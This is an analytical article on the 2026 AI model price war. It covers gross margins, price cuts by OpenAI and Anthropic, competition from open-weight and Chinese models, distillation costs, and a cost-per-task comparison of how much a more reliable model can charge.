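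Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's report on the amended prospectus. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the third quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower price will fall in the fourth.

### Why margins can rise while prices fall

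Gross margin rises when cost falls faster than price, and Anthropic's rose from about 12% to 85% in a year. Suppose Anthropic first charged $10 for a piece of work that cost it $8.80. If it later charged $4 for the same work at an 85% margin, its cost would be 60 cents. The customer would be paying 60% less, and Anthropic's cost would have fallen 93%.

Both developers attributed their September price cuts to efficiency. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited better caching and inference (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Outsiders cannot tell from a price list how much of a cut comes from lower costs and how much from a smaller margin.

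Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 to run per million tokens of output. At a price of $25 and a cost of $7, the margin is 72%. If the price fell to a quarter of that, $6.25, and the cost stayed the same, the developer would lose money on every token. Rolfes says the cost usually falls to between a half and a third of its previous level with each generation of models. With that reduction, the margin at $6.25 would be between 44% and 63%.

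Even at 63%, the developer keeps only $3.92 per million tokens, down from $18, so it has to sell 4.6 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. Demand has grown by more than that so far. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese article on Menlo's latest survey, reports that businesses' use of proprietary models rose 12.1-fold in the year to September.

In the price war, a developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models can keep all the savings until its rivals find one too. Competition then passes the savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were reducing their own ability to profit. He thinks investors are wrong to assume that better models will command higher prices, because technology does not usually reach the market that way.

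### Open-weight models and copying

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for simpler work, because many companies can run and sell the same model and none of them controls its price. American businesses did 19% of their AI work, measured in tokens, on open-weight models in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Yet the models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, according to Menlo's survey (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Open-weight models cost about 13 cents per million tokens on average, against 70 cents for proprietary models.

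Chinese models took 89% of the money spent on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, took 7%. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) suggested that weaker progress at Western developers had slowed businesses' adoption of open models. Chinese developers have since revived adoption.

Open-weight models' small share of spending understates the pressure they put on prices. 观察者网 reports that businesses were using about 2,900 trillion tokens a month on these models. That usage costs roughly $4.5 billion a year at 13 cents per million tokens, and would cost $24 billion at 70 cents. Proprietary developers have not lost the whole difference, because customers would have used far fewer tokens at the higher price.

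They have also cut their own prices in response. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a small model in April at 14 cents per million input tokens, when OpenAI had no cheap equivalent. OpenAI introduced its small model, Luna, at $1 in June and cut that to 20 cents in July. Two weeks before the July cut, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) had named cheap Chinese models as one of the threats OpenAI wanted to counter. A chart OpenAI published with the cut shows that Luna would have been a worse buy than DeepSeek's larger model at the old price. By late September the new version of Luna cost 10 cents, less than DeepSeek charged for its own latest small model.

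Some businesses go further and train an open model on their own data. The share of AI builders doing so rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and most of them needed outside help. Cursor, SpaceX's coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Mill co-founder Matt Rogers calls customers' move to cheaper models an "existential" risk for AI developers.

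A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers, a method called distillation. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $40,000 at the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, plus a smaller sum for the questions. Even 100 times as many would cost $4 million, about 0.04% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research in half a year. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and compute to train it, and it can copy only the abilities that show in the answers.

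Developers forbid this, but they have trouble knowing who their customers are. Lorica notes that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Those breaches include many things other than copying, so the figure is evidence only that such rules are hard to enforce.

### Whether a few developers can keep their prices

The best argument that AI companies can keep customers when rivals charge less is that customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Rolfes compares Claude Opus 4.8, at 60 cents an attempt, with Meta's Muse Spark, at about 13 cents. He assumes that each failed attempt costs the customer $17 in staff time, that Opus succeeds nine times out of ten and that Muse Spark succeeds three times out of four. Including staff time, a completed task then costs an average of $2.56 with Opus and $5.83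 with Muse Spark.

The same formula shows how much Opus could charge before the cheaper model became the better buy.

| Muse Spark's success rate | Its cost per finished task | Most that Opus could charge per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5.83 | $3.55 |
| 85% | $3.15 | $1.13 |
| 88% | $2.46 | $0.52 |
| 90% | $2.03 | $0.13 |

Under Rolfes's assumed success rates, Anthropic could have charged almost six times its price if the rival failed a quarter of the time, but Opus was too expensive at 60 cents once the rival's success rate came within two points. This shows how the price a model can command may fall sharply in a short time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Customers with difficult work may still need the newest model, and they account for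 a growing share of spending.

Menlo's figures support that view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, even as open models spread. Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July despite its higher prices, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'*. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says the leaders have a great advantage because their models are hard to build, though no lead is permanent.

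As a test of his own forecast, Rolfes wrote in July that the market would be in a price war if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of a flagship model by 15% or more before the end of August. On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, which he had counted as its premium model, by at least 20%. It called the cut temporary, then released a successor at half the reduced price. Anthropic kept its price until 22 September and then lowered it by 20%.

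How easily customers can switch matters more here than the number of competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of the spending in Menlo's survey, a larger share than AWS and Microsoft have of British cloud infrastructure. Yet the cloud companies have earned high returns for years, while the two AI developers cut their prices within hours of each other. Google and Meta can also sell models cheaply for as long as they like, because advertising revenue covers their costs. Rolfes estimates that Meta was already selling Muse Spark for less than it cost to run.

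In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) accepts that each model becomes a commodity but thinks critics are wrong to look for something that stops customers from switching. He thinks developers are in a race and the one that stays ahead will earn the profits. That could well be true of revenue. But a cloud provider that falls behind for a year keeps nearly all its customers, while an AI developer in this race has to pay for another round of research to keep its own.
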